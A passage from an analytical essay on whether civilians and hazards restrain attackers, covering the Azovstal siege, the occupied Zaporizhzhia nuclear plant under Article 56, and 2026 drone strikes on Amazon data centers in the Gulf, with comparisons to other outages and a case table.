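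The best evidence that concern for civilians restrained Russia is that it agreed to let them out and launched its ground assault only after the first group had left. But Boychenko was saying publicly that about 200 were still inside. If Russia had been holding back for their sake, it had good reason to wait a few more days. Having fewer civilians inside may have made the attack slightly less damaging to Russia's reputation, but that does not show that their presence had prevented it until then.

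Russia also had a reason to spare the soldiers. On 16 April Zelensky had warned that destroying the Ukrainian troops in Mariupol would end all negotiations with Russia. The threat did not depend on there being civilians in the bunkers, so any restraint it produced could easily be mistaken for concern for the civilians.

Russia therefore delayed between 21 April and 3 May mostly because it wanted to save its soldiers and was able to wait. The civilians' presence can more clearly explain the ceasefires at the end of that period.

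### How the evacuations were arranged

Shoigu said that Russia had repeatedly opened corridors for people to leave the plant and that nobody had come out. Palamar said civilians stayed because they expected Russian troops to shell them. An offer of safe passage was therefore of little use unless the people in the bunkers had reason to trust it.

Guterres raised the evacuation with Putin in Moscow on 26 April. According to UN News' *Russia agrees ‘in principle’ to UN and Red Cross involvement in evacuations* (2022), Putin accepted a role for the UN and the ICRC and left the details to talks between UN aid officials and Russia's defence ministry. Guterres met Zelensky in Kyiv two days later. The ICRC's *Ukraine*, an earlier release with the same short title, says that its staff helped the two sides agree on the time, place and route, and on who could leave. Russia's envoy at the UN later denied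 that anyone had persuaded his government, saying it opened such corridors regularly.

The operation began on 29 April. Julia, an evacuee, told Ukrainska Pravda (*Women were promised that they would be sent their husband's head*, 2022) that the first group from her shelter, mostly women and children, left on the evening of 30 April. She waited until the next morning because she would not go without her husband. Ukrainian soldiers took her group to an embankment and handed them over to Russian troops, UN and Red Cross staff, and a priest.

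The agreement had persuaded people to leave the bunkers, but before the buses could go on to Ukrainian territory, the evacuees had to go through a Russian "filtration" camp. Russian personnel made them undress, looked for tattoos and scars, and read the messages on their phones. Some women with acquaintances in the Ukrainian army or police said they were threatened.

Martin Griffiths, the UN's humanitarian chief, told the Security Council on 5 May that the pauses had largely held (United Nations' *Third Humanitarian Convoy under Way to Evacuate Civilians from Besieged Ukraine City*). Ukrainian accounts of a new ceasefire, due to run from 5 to 7 May, are less favourable. Palamar said nobody could leave on the 5th because of the assault. On 6 May Russian troops fired on a vehicle sent to collect civilians and killed three soldiers, according to Militarnyi's *All children, women, and elderly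 were evacuated from the Azovstal plant* (2022). Fifty people still got out that day.

### What the defenders lost when the civilians left

The evacuations got at least 152 people away from bombs, hunger and untreated illness. They also left the defenders without their best argument for a ceasefire. Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to the mayor, said that Russian troops resumed their assault as soon as a UN convoy had left the Donetsk region, and tried to break in over the bridge that the evacuees had used. This is one side's account, but ISW also reported on 3 May that the attacks had resumed after the first evacuation.

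Some of the soldiers' families saw the danger. When the first evacuees arrived in Zaporizhzhia, a small group of women held up signs asking for the fighters to be let out too. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2022), another relative, whose husband was in the plant, said "They're abandoning our soldiers." The wounded could not go with the civilians because the Ukrainian military thought their presence would endanger the buses.

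On the other hand, the civilians had been eating the garrison's food. Nadiia, an 18-year-old evacuee, told Ukrainska Pravda that in the last month soldiers gave their own food and water to the civilians and ate once a day, if at all. Sheltering several hundred people makes supplies run out sooner, which helps an attacker who is prepared to wait. The evacuation would have made the garrison's remaining food last longer, but it did not help the wounded, who had almost no medicine.

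The defenders held out for more than a week after Vereshchuk announced on 7 May that all women, children and elderly people had left. Russia and Ukraine then negotiated the removal of 264 wounded soldiers on 16 May, and the rest surrendered over the next few days. Russia claimed 2,439 prisoners (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Azovstal steelworks under full Russian control* (2022)). Russia did not quickly storm the last tunnels after the civilians left, which is further evidence that depth and the likely losses in underground fighting had been protecting the garrison all along.

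### Whether the defenders held civilians as shields

Russia's defence ministry accused the defenders of keeping civilians in the plant as human shields, and Putin compared them to Islamic State. On 1 May the ministry announced that it had rescued 80 civilians "held by the Ukrainian nationalists". Russian state television showed people who said that Ukrainian forces had kept them in cages. VOA's *Russia’s False Claims About Azovstal Evacuation* calls the ministry's statement false and notes that the television reports never explained how these people had escaped. VOA is a US government broadcaster, so it is not a neutral source.

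The Azov Regiment answered that the civilians were "our wives, children and parents" and had chosen to stay because they feared Russian troops. Fourteen-year-old Vova said his father, a soldier, had brought the family to Azovstal because he thought it was the safest place.

Several evacuees denied that anyone had held them. Elina Tsybulchenko, who had worked at the plant, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia storms Mariupol steel plant as some evacuees reach safety* that soldiers told civilians they were free to go but would be risking their lives. The worker who spoke to DW gave the same account and said she and her husband had left and returned several times while they still could.

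These women spoke from Ukrainian-held territory, where there was pressure to support the troops. Natalia Usmanova had more reason to be careful about criticising Russia, since she gave her interview in a village under separatist control. In the version SBS News published as *We didn't see the sun for so long* (2022), she described her terror that Russian bombs would bring down the bunker and did not accuse the defenders of anything. The people on Russian television were also speaking under Russian control, and Nadiia said her questioners at the camp had tried to get evacuees to speak badly of Ukrainian soldiers.

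Based on this testimony, Azovstal was mainly a case of co-location. Families and troops went to the same bunkers because these were the strongest in the city, and Russian fire then made it dangerous to leave. The defenders did publish videos of children underground while calling for help, which may have increased the pressure on Russia to allow an evacuation. But they were asking for civilians to be let out, which suggests they did not plan to keep them as shields.

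### The value of the steelworks

Azovstal was one of the largest metalworks in Europe, and Russia intended to keep Mariupol. In late March, a senior official of Russia's ruling party promised that the country would "restore everything" there. Russia therefore had an economic reason to take the plant intact.

Russia bombed the plant anyway. Katia, who had sheltered there with two children, said that the factory no longer existed and that only storage buildings remained. In WHYY's *Ukraine*, the Associated Press analysed satellite photographs from 6 May that showed large holes in the roofs, including the roof of a building under which fighters and civilians were probably hiding. Putin's reported reasons for calling off the assault did not include saving the steelworks, and nothing about the bombardment suggests that the plant's industrial value protected any part of it.

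## A nuclear power plant as military cover at Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops have occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine since 4 March 2022. Azovstal's industrial value did not stop Russia from bombing it, because the loss of a steelworks falls mainly on its owner, but a ruined nuclear plant can contaminate land on both sides of a front line. The soldiers at Zaporizhzhia live and park above ground, among industrial buildings that artillery could easily hit, so the depth of a bunker cannot explain any restraint in attacking them. The main danger in attacking them comes from the plant itself rather than from people near it.

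### Russian troops among the reactors

The plant has six reactors and is Europe's largest. During Russia's seizure of the plant, a projectile badly damaged its training centre, a laboratory and an administrative building, according to *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The reactors were not damaged. DiXi Group (2026), a Ukrainian think tank, calls the seizure the first military occupation of an operational nuclear power plant. Ukrainian staff kept running the reactors under a Russian commander, with specialists from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, on site.

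In August 2022 Ukraine's nuclear regulator told the IAEA that more than 40 pieces of military equipment were at the plant. IAEA inspectors who arrived on 1 September saw military trucks in the turbine halls of Units 1 and 2, and other vehicles under the walkway connecting the reactors. Cyprus Mail's *Power cut after blasts near Ukraine nuclear plant* (2022) reports that Moscow denied using the plant as a shield and said its troops were guarding it. However, guarding the plant does not require parking trucks in turbine halls, which few attackers would risk shelling.

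Ukrainian officials also accused Russia of firing from the plant and its surroundings at Nikopol and Marhanets, towns across the Dnipro. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said in August 2022 that Russia was doing this because it knew Ukraine could not shoot back. Ukraine and the United States both had an interest in making the accusation. More neutral evidence came in November 2023, when IAEA staff heard rocket fire close to the plant. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, spoke of "the apparent firing of rockets from near the plant" (Fenbert 2023, *IAEA*, Kyiv Independent). This supports the claim that Russia used the area for attacks, but it does not establish that launchers were on the site itself.

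### Ukraine's response

Ukraine still attacked the garrison. In July 2022 its military intelligence service said it had used small explosive drones against Russian tents and a rocket launcher at the site. A drone carries far less explosive than an artillery barrage and is easier to aim at a tent, so the reactors seem to have changed Ukraine's choice of weapon.

The decision rule helps to explain why the weapon matters so much, because even a small chance of disaster can make a strike worse than waiting. In the earlier example, with *w* at 1, an air strike was worth 20 and waiting was worth 10. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strike also has a 1 percent chance of causing a radioactive release that would do 5,000 units of harm. The expected harm *C* rises by 50, the strike is now worth −30, and the attacker waits. If a lighter weapon with the same chance of success cuts the risk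 of a release to 1 in 10,000, *C* rises by only 0.5 and the strike is worthwhile again.

The Times of London reported in April 2023 that Ukraine had also tried to retake the plant, sending several hundred special forces across the river by boat in October 2022. An officer said the planners had expected an infantry fight because they thought Russia would not be able to use artillery around a nuclear plant. Russian tanks and artillery fired on the boats while they were still on the water, and the attempt failed. The planners had overlooked that shells fired from the plant land away from the reactors. The hazard restrains fire towards the plant much more than fire from it, which favours whoever occupies the site.

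The failed landing also shows that the reactors can explain only part of Russia's hold on the plant. A wide river, minefields and artillery would have made the site hard to retake even without the reactors.

### Attacks that still took place

Repeated shelling in August 2022 damaged the plant's power equipment, fire station and spent fuel storage area, and injured a worker. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other, the Jerusalem Post reported, while the IAEA blamed neither. Amnesty International had local accounts of the shelling but could not verify them.

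Drone strikes damaged one reactor's containment structure in April 2024 without causing a release, according to Mayhew's *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (2025). The next direct hit on the site came on 30 May 2026, when a drone struck a turbine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*. The Kyiv Independent's *Power to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant cut, restored, IAEA says* reports that a drone explosion in August 2026 killed one person and injured 15 at a bus stop used by staff. It also lists drone attacks, reported in October, that damaged transformers at the neighbouring thermal power station.

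The location of an attack gives some indication of who was responsible. Russia holds the thermal power station, so Ukraine had more reason to attack it. UNN's *IAEA is negotiating a ninth truce at the Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) reports that Ukraine's state nuclear company, Energoatom, blamed Russian shelling for the latest cut to the nuclear plant's power line, on the right bank of the Dnipro. Ukraine holds that bank and had little reason to shell it. *Ceasefire Expected on December 5 to Allow for ZNPP Power Line Repairs* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, mentions only Ukrainian attacks on the plant. Both armies have probably endangered the plant's electricity supply, although neither admits it.

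### Why a plant that is switched off needs electricity

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. Pumps must circulate water through the reactor and the pools that hold spent fuel. If the pumps stop for long enough, the water boils away, and the fuel can overheat, melt and release radioactive material. Carlson (2022), in *Prohibition of military attacks on nuclear facilities*, considers loss of cooling the most likely kind of accident at the plant, because the containment around each reactor should withstand all but very heavy shelling.

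A running reactor can power its own pumps. When the plant lost its external lines on 25 August 2022, Unit 6 supplied its own electricity while emergency diesel generators started at the other five. The plant has generated no electricity since 11 September 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026). Shutting down let the fuel begin to cool, but it left the pumps dependent on outside lines and diesel, so an artillery shell that hits a pylon many kilometres away can endanger the reactors.

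The danger from any one power cut has fallen since then. Carlson wrote in September 2022 that the fuel would need reliable cooling for many months, perhaps a year or more. By November 2026 all six reactors were in cold shutdown. During a power cut that month, staff turned off every pump that removes heat from the reactors and ran only the pumps for two spent-fuel pools. The coolant warmed but stayed within its limits, so staff needed to restart the reactor pumps only occasionally.

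Long outages remain dangerous because the generators can break down or run out of fuel. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026) argues that the risk builds through smaller problems, including lost power, damaged radiation monitors and exhausted or frightened staff. A rule that only forbids hitting the reactor would not cover most of these problems.

### The record of power losses

Before the invasion, the plant had ten external power lines. By 2026 it depended on one, a 330-kilovolt line called Ferosplavna-1. The IAEA counts 28 complete losses of off-site power between February 2022 and the end of November 2026. The IAEA's *Update 333* describes the 12th, on 13 December 2025, so up to 16 of the 28 happened in 2026. Energoatom's count is slightly higher, with 16 in 2026 by 8 November.

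Some outages have lasted a few hours or less, according to the IAEA's *Update 300* (2025) and *Update 348* (2026), while another lasted nearly a month, according to Infokava's *Russia proposes local ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) and UNIAN's *Russia has proposed a local ceasefire around the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* cover two of the more recent outages.

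| Start of outage | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | More than 3.5 hours | IAEA |
| September 2025 | Almost a month | Infokava |
| 13 December 2025 (12th) | More than 2 hours | IAEA |
| 26 April 2026 (15th) | About 1 hour | IAEA |
| August 2026 | 18 days | World Nuclear News |
| 8 November 2026 (27th) | More than 12 hours | UNIAN |
| 25 November 2026 (28th) | Continuing on 1 December | Infokava |

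### Article 56

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack may cause severe civilian losses by releasing "dangerous forces" such as radiation. The same ban covers other military targets at or near the site, such as a rocket launcher parked beside a reactor.

The rule is stricter than proportionality. Zeith and Giorgou, legal advisers to the ICRC, write in *Dangerous forces* (2022) that no military advantage, however great, can justify an attack covered by the ban. The ban applies if the attack *may* cause a severe release, even if the attacker does not expect one. They say the attacker must establish that the attack cannot cause such a release. A small drone aimed at tents well away from critical equipment might pass that test, but a salvo of unguided rockets would not.

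A power station loses this special protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Supplying a general grid that the army also uses is not direct enough, according to Zeith and Giorgou. The Zaporizhzhia plant generates no electricity, so it cannot meet this exception. A similar exception applies to nearby military targets that give the same kind of support. Ukraine could invoke it against artillery at the plant, but would have to show that it had no other way to stop the firing. Proportionality and the duty to take precautions would still apply.

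Mayhew cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which says an attacker can cut a plant's power lines instead of hitting the plant. That advice suits a plant that is sending electricity to an army. At Zaporizhzhia, the remaining line carries electricity into the plant, and cutting it creates the danger that Article 56 is meant to prevent.

Defenders must also try to keep military objectives away from the plant, though they may install weapons solely to defend it. Zeith and Giorgou accept that defending it could include using anti-aircraft weapons and even firing on guns that are shelling the plant. Russia can therefore argue that some of its forces are permitted there, but shelling a town across the river would not count as defending the plant.

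Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol. Russia partly withdrew in 2019, but Carlson explains that it withdrew only its acceptance of an international fact-finding commission. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties, but customary law still requires them to take particular care around such sites. Britain joined with a reservation refusing "absolute protection" to installations that may contribute to an enemy's war effort (the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*). Article 56 also does not cover research reactors, reprocessing plants or separate stores of spent fuel, some of which could release a great deal of radiation.

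### Five principles and a hazard both sides share

In May 2023 Grossi presented five principles to the UN Security Council. Nobody should attack the plant or launch attacks from it. Nobody should base heavy weapons there, or troops who could attack from it. Nobody should put its off-site power at risk. All equipment essential to its safety should be protected from attack and sabotage. Nobody should do anything to undermine these principles.

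The principles require less than the UN secretary-general did in 2022, when he called for Russia to withdraw and for a demilitarised zone. The IAEA cannot enforce even these, and the armies have often ignored them, as the later drone strikes and power cuts show. The agency has had more success with specific repairs, for which it has arranged eight local ceasefires. One ceasefire allowed engineers to repair a backup transformer near the thermal power station, but fighting had destroyed the transformer again by March 2026.

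The plant was running on diesel again at the start of December 2026. On 26 November, the IAEA had estimated that the plant had enough fuel for more than ten days, after staff switched off the site's heating to save diesel (World Nuclear News, *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026). Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, announced that a ninth ceasefire should begin on 5 December. Sputnik quoted him as saying an agreement had been reached, but Rosatom's press service said Ukraine had not yet replied (*Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line*, 2026).

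Russia has an obvious interest in these repairs, because a radioactive release would reach its own soldiers and Rosatom's staff first and could contaminate territory it wants to keep. *A Case for Military Proportionality*, published by the US Army War College, notes that attacks on nuclear sites can also poison the area where an army has to operate and cause evacuations that slow its movements. Russia could not deliberately cause a meltdown at Zaporizhzhia without endangering its own garrison, so a threat to do so would be much less believable than a threat by a guard in a Gaza tunnel to shoot a hostage, since the shot itself would not endanger the guard.

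Ukraine has even more to lose, because the surrounding land and most of the people at risk are Ukrainian. An attacker with no territory nearby would have less reason to hold back. Earlier attackers usually avoided this risk by striking reactors before they started up, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, although their main aim was to stop a weapons programme.

The shared hazard has protected the reactors better than it has protected the equipment they rely on. Either army can damage a power line or transformer and expect the backup generators to prevent an accident while the IAEA negotiates a repair. Each attack of this kind is far less risky than shelling a reactor, but the plant has lost all outside power 28 times, and the generators could have failed each time.

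## What happens to civilians when a data center is attacked or fails

The Zaporizhzhia plant has survived its power losses because backup generators kept the essential pumps running. Data centers have similar backup power, and many of their customers keep copies of their data and software at other sites. The better these backups work, the less harm to the public an attacker would expect from hitting one building.

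A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. It draws power from the local grid and keeps batteries and generators in reserve. Companies such as Amazon rent out space on "cloud" sites, where banks, shops and governments run their public services. Sites that train AI models use dense racks of graphics processors, each of which draws over 100 kilowatts, according to Modern War Institute, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. If a training site stops, the developer loses time but can usually resume from a saved copy, whereas an outage at a cloud site may leave a bank's customers unable to pay for anything. Many sites don't fit neatly into either group, because operators are refitting older buildings to hold both kinds of processor and because finished AI models also need computers to serve their users.

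### The strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host US bases. In early March, drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged the structures and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage.

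AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometres of one another. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. This largely worked in Bahrain at first. According to AWS notices copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), engineers moved most services' traffic out of the damaged zone on 2 March, and machines already running in the other zones were unaffected. In the UAE, the strikes disabled most of two of the three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones at once defeated the standard recovery plans, which are designed for a fire or power cut that hits only one.

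Khan (2026), in *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted*, reported that on 2 March phone banking was unavailable at Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic, and digital banking was unavailable at First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB). ADCB restored its digital services after about 48 hours, and its platforms for companies kept working throughout, according to The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48 hour disruption* (2026). ADCB did not name the cause. The timing suggests that the strikes caused the disruptions, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the AWS outages had affected some banking operations, but nobody has publicly traced each bank's failure to a particular building.

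Other services came back within days. EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and several financial apps were working again. It said AWS's main storage service was handling new data better but still could not reliably retrieve data stored before the strikes.

### Moving services abroad

For about 18 hours, AWS's notices on Bahrain described a "localized power issue" and mostly suggested using another zone or restoring from backups. Once AWS acknowledged the drone strikes, it advised customers to consider leaving the Middle East regions for sites in the United States, Europe or Asia. Kong, whose software manages traffic between applications, had already set up a read-only copy of its control system by the evening of 2 March, according to its status report, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Customers' systems could connect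 to the copy, but nobody could change their settings.

Banks also faced a legal obstacle, because Gulf states usually require them to keep customer data inside the country. A bank with a backup site in Frankfurt might not be allowed to use it. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UAE's central bank issued short-term permits to move some data abroad. By then, the banks had already had several days of disruption.

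The damage grew over the following months. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* and MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a running status report from a database company that uses AWS, describe the main stages.

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Two of three zones badly impaired | One zone impaired |
| 1 April | Two zones still impaired | MongoDB's customers can't run, move or restore their systems |
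| 30 April | AWS expects recovery to take several months | AWS expects recovery to take several months |
| 15 September | AWS can't recover data held only in one zone | AWS can't restore access to the region |

Most Bahrain customers had moved before the region became unavailable. The first strike left two zones working, so customers could still copy their data, and those who left in the following weeks kept it. Those who waited had to rely on whatever backups they had elsewhere. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes AWS as saying that most UAE customers had also resumed operations in other regions. AWS has not published how many customers failed to do this or what they lost.

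### Iran's stated reasons

In March, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said through the Fars news agency that it had hit the Bahrain site to determine the role of such data centers in supporting US military and intelligence operations, according to Minval Politika's *Иран ударил по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*. The stated purpose is odd, because bombing a data center is a poor way to learn what its computers do.

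On 2 April the IRGC said it had attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain and an Oracle data center in Dubai, this time in retaliation for assassinations (Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). Dubai's media office dismissed the Oracle claim as "fake news". A day later it confirmed that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the facade of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, injuring nobody (W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*). Modern War Institute nonetheless lists the incident as damage to an Oracle data center. Debris on a facade doesn't necessarily interrupt computing, so the incident is little evidence of what civilians lose when a site fails.

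In July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure with cruise missiles, in response to US strikes on Iran's unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant (AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*). No independent source has verified the claim. AWS's Bahrain region was already offline, and the company's status page showed no new damage (BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*).

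Iran also made a general legal argument, calling the civilian-owned sites "functional extensions of adversarial power", as quoted in Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026). Under the rule on military objectives, that argument works only if the US military's use of these particular sites contributed effectively to its operations. In its reported statements, the IRGC asserts such use but doesn't identify the systems involved. Even if the IRGC was right, the proportionality rule would still require it to take into account the harm to everyone else who relied on the buildings. Attacking a data center in retaliation for an assassination or a strike on a power plant doesn't make the data center a military objective.

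### Deterrence or attraction

Civilians' dependence on the data centers did not deter Iran from attacking them. The sites served banks, businesses and government departments, and Iran claimed further attacks after the first ones had visibly disrupted those services.

Modern War Institute argues that dependence makes data centers attractive targets, because one strike hurts every organisation that uses the site. On this reading, Iran wanted to punish US companies and their regional customers and to threaten worse. In the decision rule, disruption to the public would then add to *V*, the value of destroying the target, instead of counting against the attack through *wC*, so a site would be more likely to be hit if more people relied on it.

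It is plausible that Iran wanted to cut off civilians, but its statements do not establish this. In them, Iran complained about US military operations and American companies, not about bank customers. Iran was also striking military bases and energy facilities across the Middle East, so it had not singled out data centers. The July claim concerned a cloud region that had been offline for more than three months, where a missile could disrupt very little. A desire for publicity, or hostility to a well-known American company, explains that claim better than a wish to cut off civilians.

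Iran also had little to lose from these outages, because the customers were mostly in countries it was already attacking. A radioactive release at Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, would reach Russia's own soldiers. The outages were inconvenient and expensive but caused no known deaths, so we can't tell from this case how an attacker would treat a data center that hospital patients clearly depended on.

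### The fire in South Korea

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for the South Korean government. Workers had been preparing to move the servers' backup batteries. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and officials shut down hundreds more to protect them. The interior ministry eventually counted 709 interrupted systems.

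People temporarily lost online access to government certificates, mobile identity cards and the post office's banking services. The 119 emergency line could still take voice calls but not text or video reports, which matter most to people who cannot speak or hear. Postal banking returned within days. About two weeks after the fire, only around a third of the systems were working, and it took about three months to restore them all.

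The Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online storage system that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files and had no outside backup because officials considered it too large to copy. Like the data that AWS lost in the Gulf, these files existed at only one site, so repairing the building could not restore them.

### A cloud outage without physical damage

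The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 involved no damage to buildings but affected far more people than the Gulf strikes. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) traces it to two automated programs that were updating the address of a database service called DynamoDB. One program was running late and overwrote a newer set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the address empty, so other software could no longer find the database.

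Engineers restored the address in under three hours. By then, other AWS services that depend on DynamoDB had failed, including the one that starts new virtual servers, and clearing the backlog took until the afternoon. The whole disruption lasted about 15 hours. It affected the messaging apps Signal and Snapchat, as well as Lloyds Bank and the tax authority in Britain, across the Atlantic from the fault.

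AP likewise notes that earlier AWS software failures caused global outages, while the drone damage stayed local. Spare zones protect against a fire or a bomb because these hit only one place, but they help much less when every zone relies on the same faulty record.

### Hospitals during the CrowdStrike failure

The best measurements of the effect on hospitals come from a failure outside the data center. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Staff often had to repair the machines by hand, one at a time. An intact copy of a hospital's data elsewhere was of limited use while its bedside computers would not start.

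Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to see which hospital services stopped responding. They found disruptions at 759 (34 percent) of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. Of 1,098 services that went down, they classed 239 as directly involved in patient care, including health records and imaging. About 58 percent of the services were back within six hours, and about 8 percent were out for more than two days.

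The study did not measure whether patients died or got worse. A scan can show that a records system is unreachable, but not whether a nurse had a printed copy or a doctor missed an allergy as a result. CrowdStrike rejected the findings, partly because the researchers had not confirmed the disruptions with the hospitals. That criticism is fair for any individual entry but less persuasive against the overall pattern, because the outages appeared across hundreds of hospitals on the day of the update.

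A six-hour failure can still be serious for someone who arrives at a hospital with a stroke in the first hour. But these figures measure lost services, and estimating deaths from them would require records of what happened to the patients.

### What a sudden loss of demand does to the grid

An attack or an emergency shutdown can also affect people who use none of a data center's services. A power grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators briefly produce too much. Their turbines speed up, which raises the frequency of the current across the grid. Voltage rises too, mainly near the site, because the lines carry less current and so lose less voltage. If either goes too high, protective equipment can disconnect generators or other customers.

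On 10 July 2024 this happened on a large scale in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). A surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The fault recurred as automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds.

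Data centers can run on batteries through a single voltage dip. But the controls at many sites counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the building to backup power until someone reconnected it to the grid by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centers. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, compared with a normal 60, and voltage rose to about 7 percent above its nominal level. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, which normally raise it, and the grid remained stable.

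The 2024 event was not a disaster, but NERC is concerned that planners had studied the sudden loss of a large power station much more thoroughly than the sudden loss of a large group of customers. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending that utilities study how such customers' equipment behaves during faults and agree technical requirements with them before connecting them. The potential loss is growing. The Modern War Institute reports that one planned campus in Texas would need 11 gigawatts, which is over seven times the demand that disappeared in Virginia. The hazard comes mainly from how quickly demand drops, since generators can adjust to a reduction that operators spread over minutes or hours.

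### Which harms the backups prevented

Backups worked best when a company had a recent copy of its data in another region and had prepared to run from it. The destruction of an AWS building in the UAE disrupted such a company for hours or days. A second zone nearby was enough for the first strike in Bahrain but not for the strikes in the UAE, because a war can damage several sites within 100 kilometres of one another.

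Backups did not save data stored in only one place or make up for permissions that a bank had not obtained in advance. They also gave little protection when faulty software reached every site or every bedside computer at once. The most important backup for patients may be a paper chart or a telephone, but the hospital study did not measure how well those worked.

Backup power itself sometimes created the danger. In Virginia, switching to it protected the data centers' computers but caused a problem for the grid. In Daejeon, batteries meant to keep government services running started the fire that shut those services down.

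## What the wartime cases share and where they differ

Iran hit Amazon's data centers even though banks and government departments relied on them, and Israel bombed Hezbollah's headquarters even though families lived above it. In other cases, attackers waited, sent in infantry or left the site alone. The table compares the wartime cases and omits the fire in Daejeon and the software failures, because nobody attacked those systems.

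| Case | Who was at risk | Whose people | Attacker's alternative | Effect on the attack | What ended the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza tunnels with hostages | 207 people taken alive | Mostly Israeli | Searches, rescues or a deal | Some strikes cancelled, others delayed or altered | Unclear, because a ceasefire came with the last releases |
| Homes above Gaza's tunnels | Residents | Palestinian | Warnings or ground raids | Small; some attacks delayed | Evacuation, or higher limits on civilian deaths |
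| Al-Shifa Hospital, 2023 | Patients and displaced people | Palestinian | Siege and ground raid | Altered | Troops reached the site |
| European Hospital, 2025 | Patients | Palestinian | Waiting, with a risk of escape | No delay; aim possibly altered | No clear restraint |
| Hezbollah headquarters, 2024 | Residents | Lebanese | Waiting, with a risk of escape | None | No restraint |
| Al-Sahel Hospital, 2024 | Patients | Lebanese | Watching the site | Strike ruled out | No known end |
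| East Mosul | Residents | Iraqi | Infantry with limited air support | Altered | Heavy infantry losses |
| West Mosul | Residents in crowded houses | Iraqi | Slower infantry fighting | Small and local | Little restraint to end |
| Azovstal | At least 152 civilians | Ukrainian | Siege | Short ceasefires | Assault began after the first group left |
| Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | People on both sides of the front | Ukrainian and Russian | Small drones, or waiting | Altered | Still partly in force |
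| Amazon's Gulf sites | Users of banks and other services | Mainly residents of Gulf states | Other targets | None | No restraint |

Six of the 11 cases involve Israel, so they are not 11 independent tests. The entries on effects are judgements, because several attackers had other reasons to wait.

### Attackers' own people and other civilians

Israel's conduct in Gaza is the best evidence that attackers hold back more for their own people, because the same air force had to consider hostages and Palestinian civilians at the same time. Israel called off strikes on places known to hold hostages, but let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike on one low-ranking fighter.

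Nationality may not explain the whole difference. The hostages were more important to Israel, but protecting them also restricted the bombing less. Israel could avoid places where hostages might be and still bomb most of Gaza, while sparing every home above a tunnel would have meant giving up much of the air campaign.

Mosul is the main exception. Iraq was attacking a city of its own citizens, and it limited its fire in the east but bombarded the west heavily a few months later. Al-Sahel is an exception in the other direction, since Israel ruled out bombing the hospital even though its patients were Lebanese. Azovstal and the Gulf strikes provide little evidence either way, because neither attacker had many of its own people at the target.

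### Delays and final outcomes

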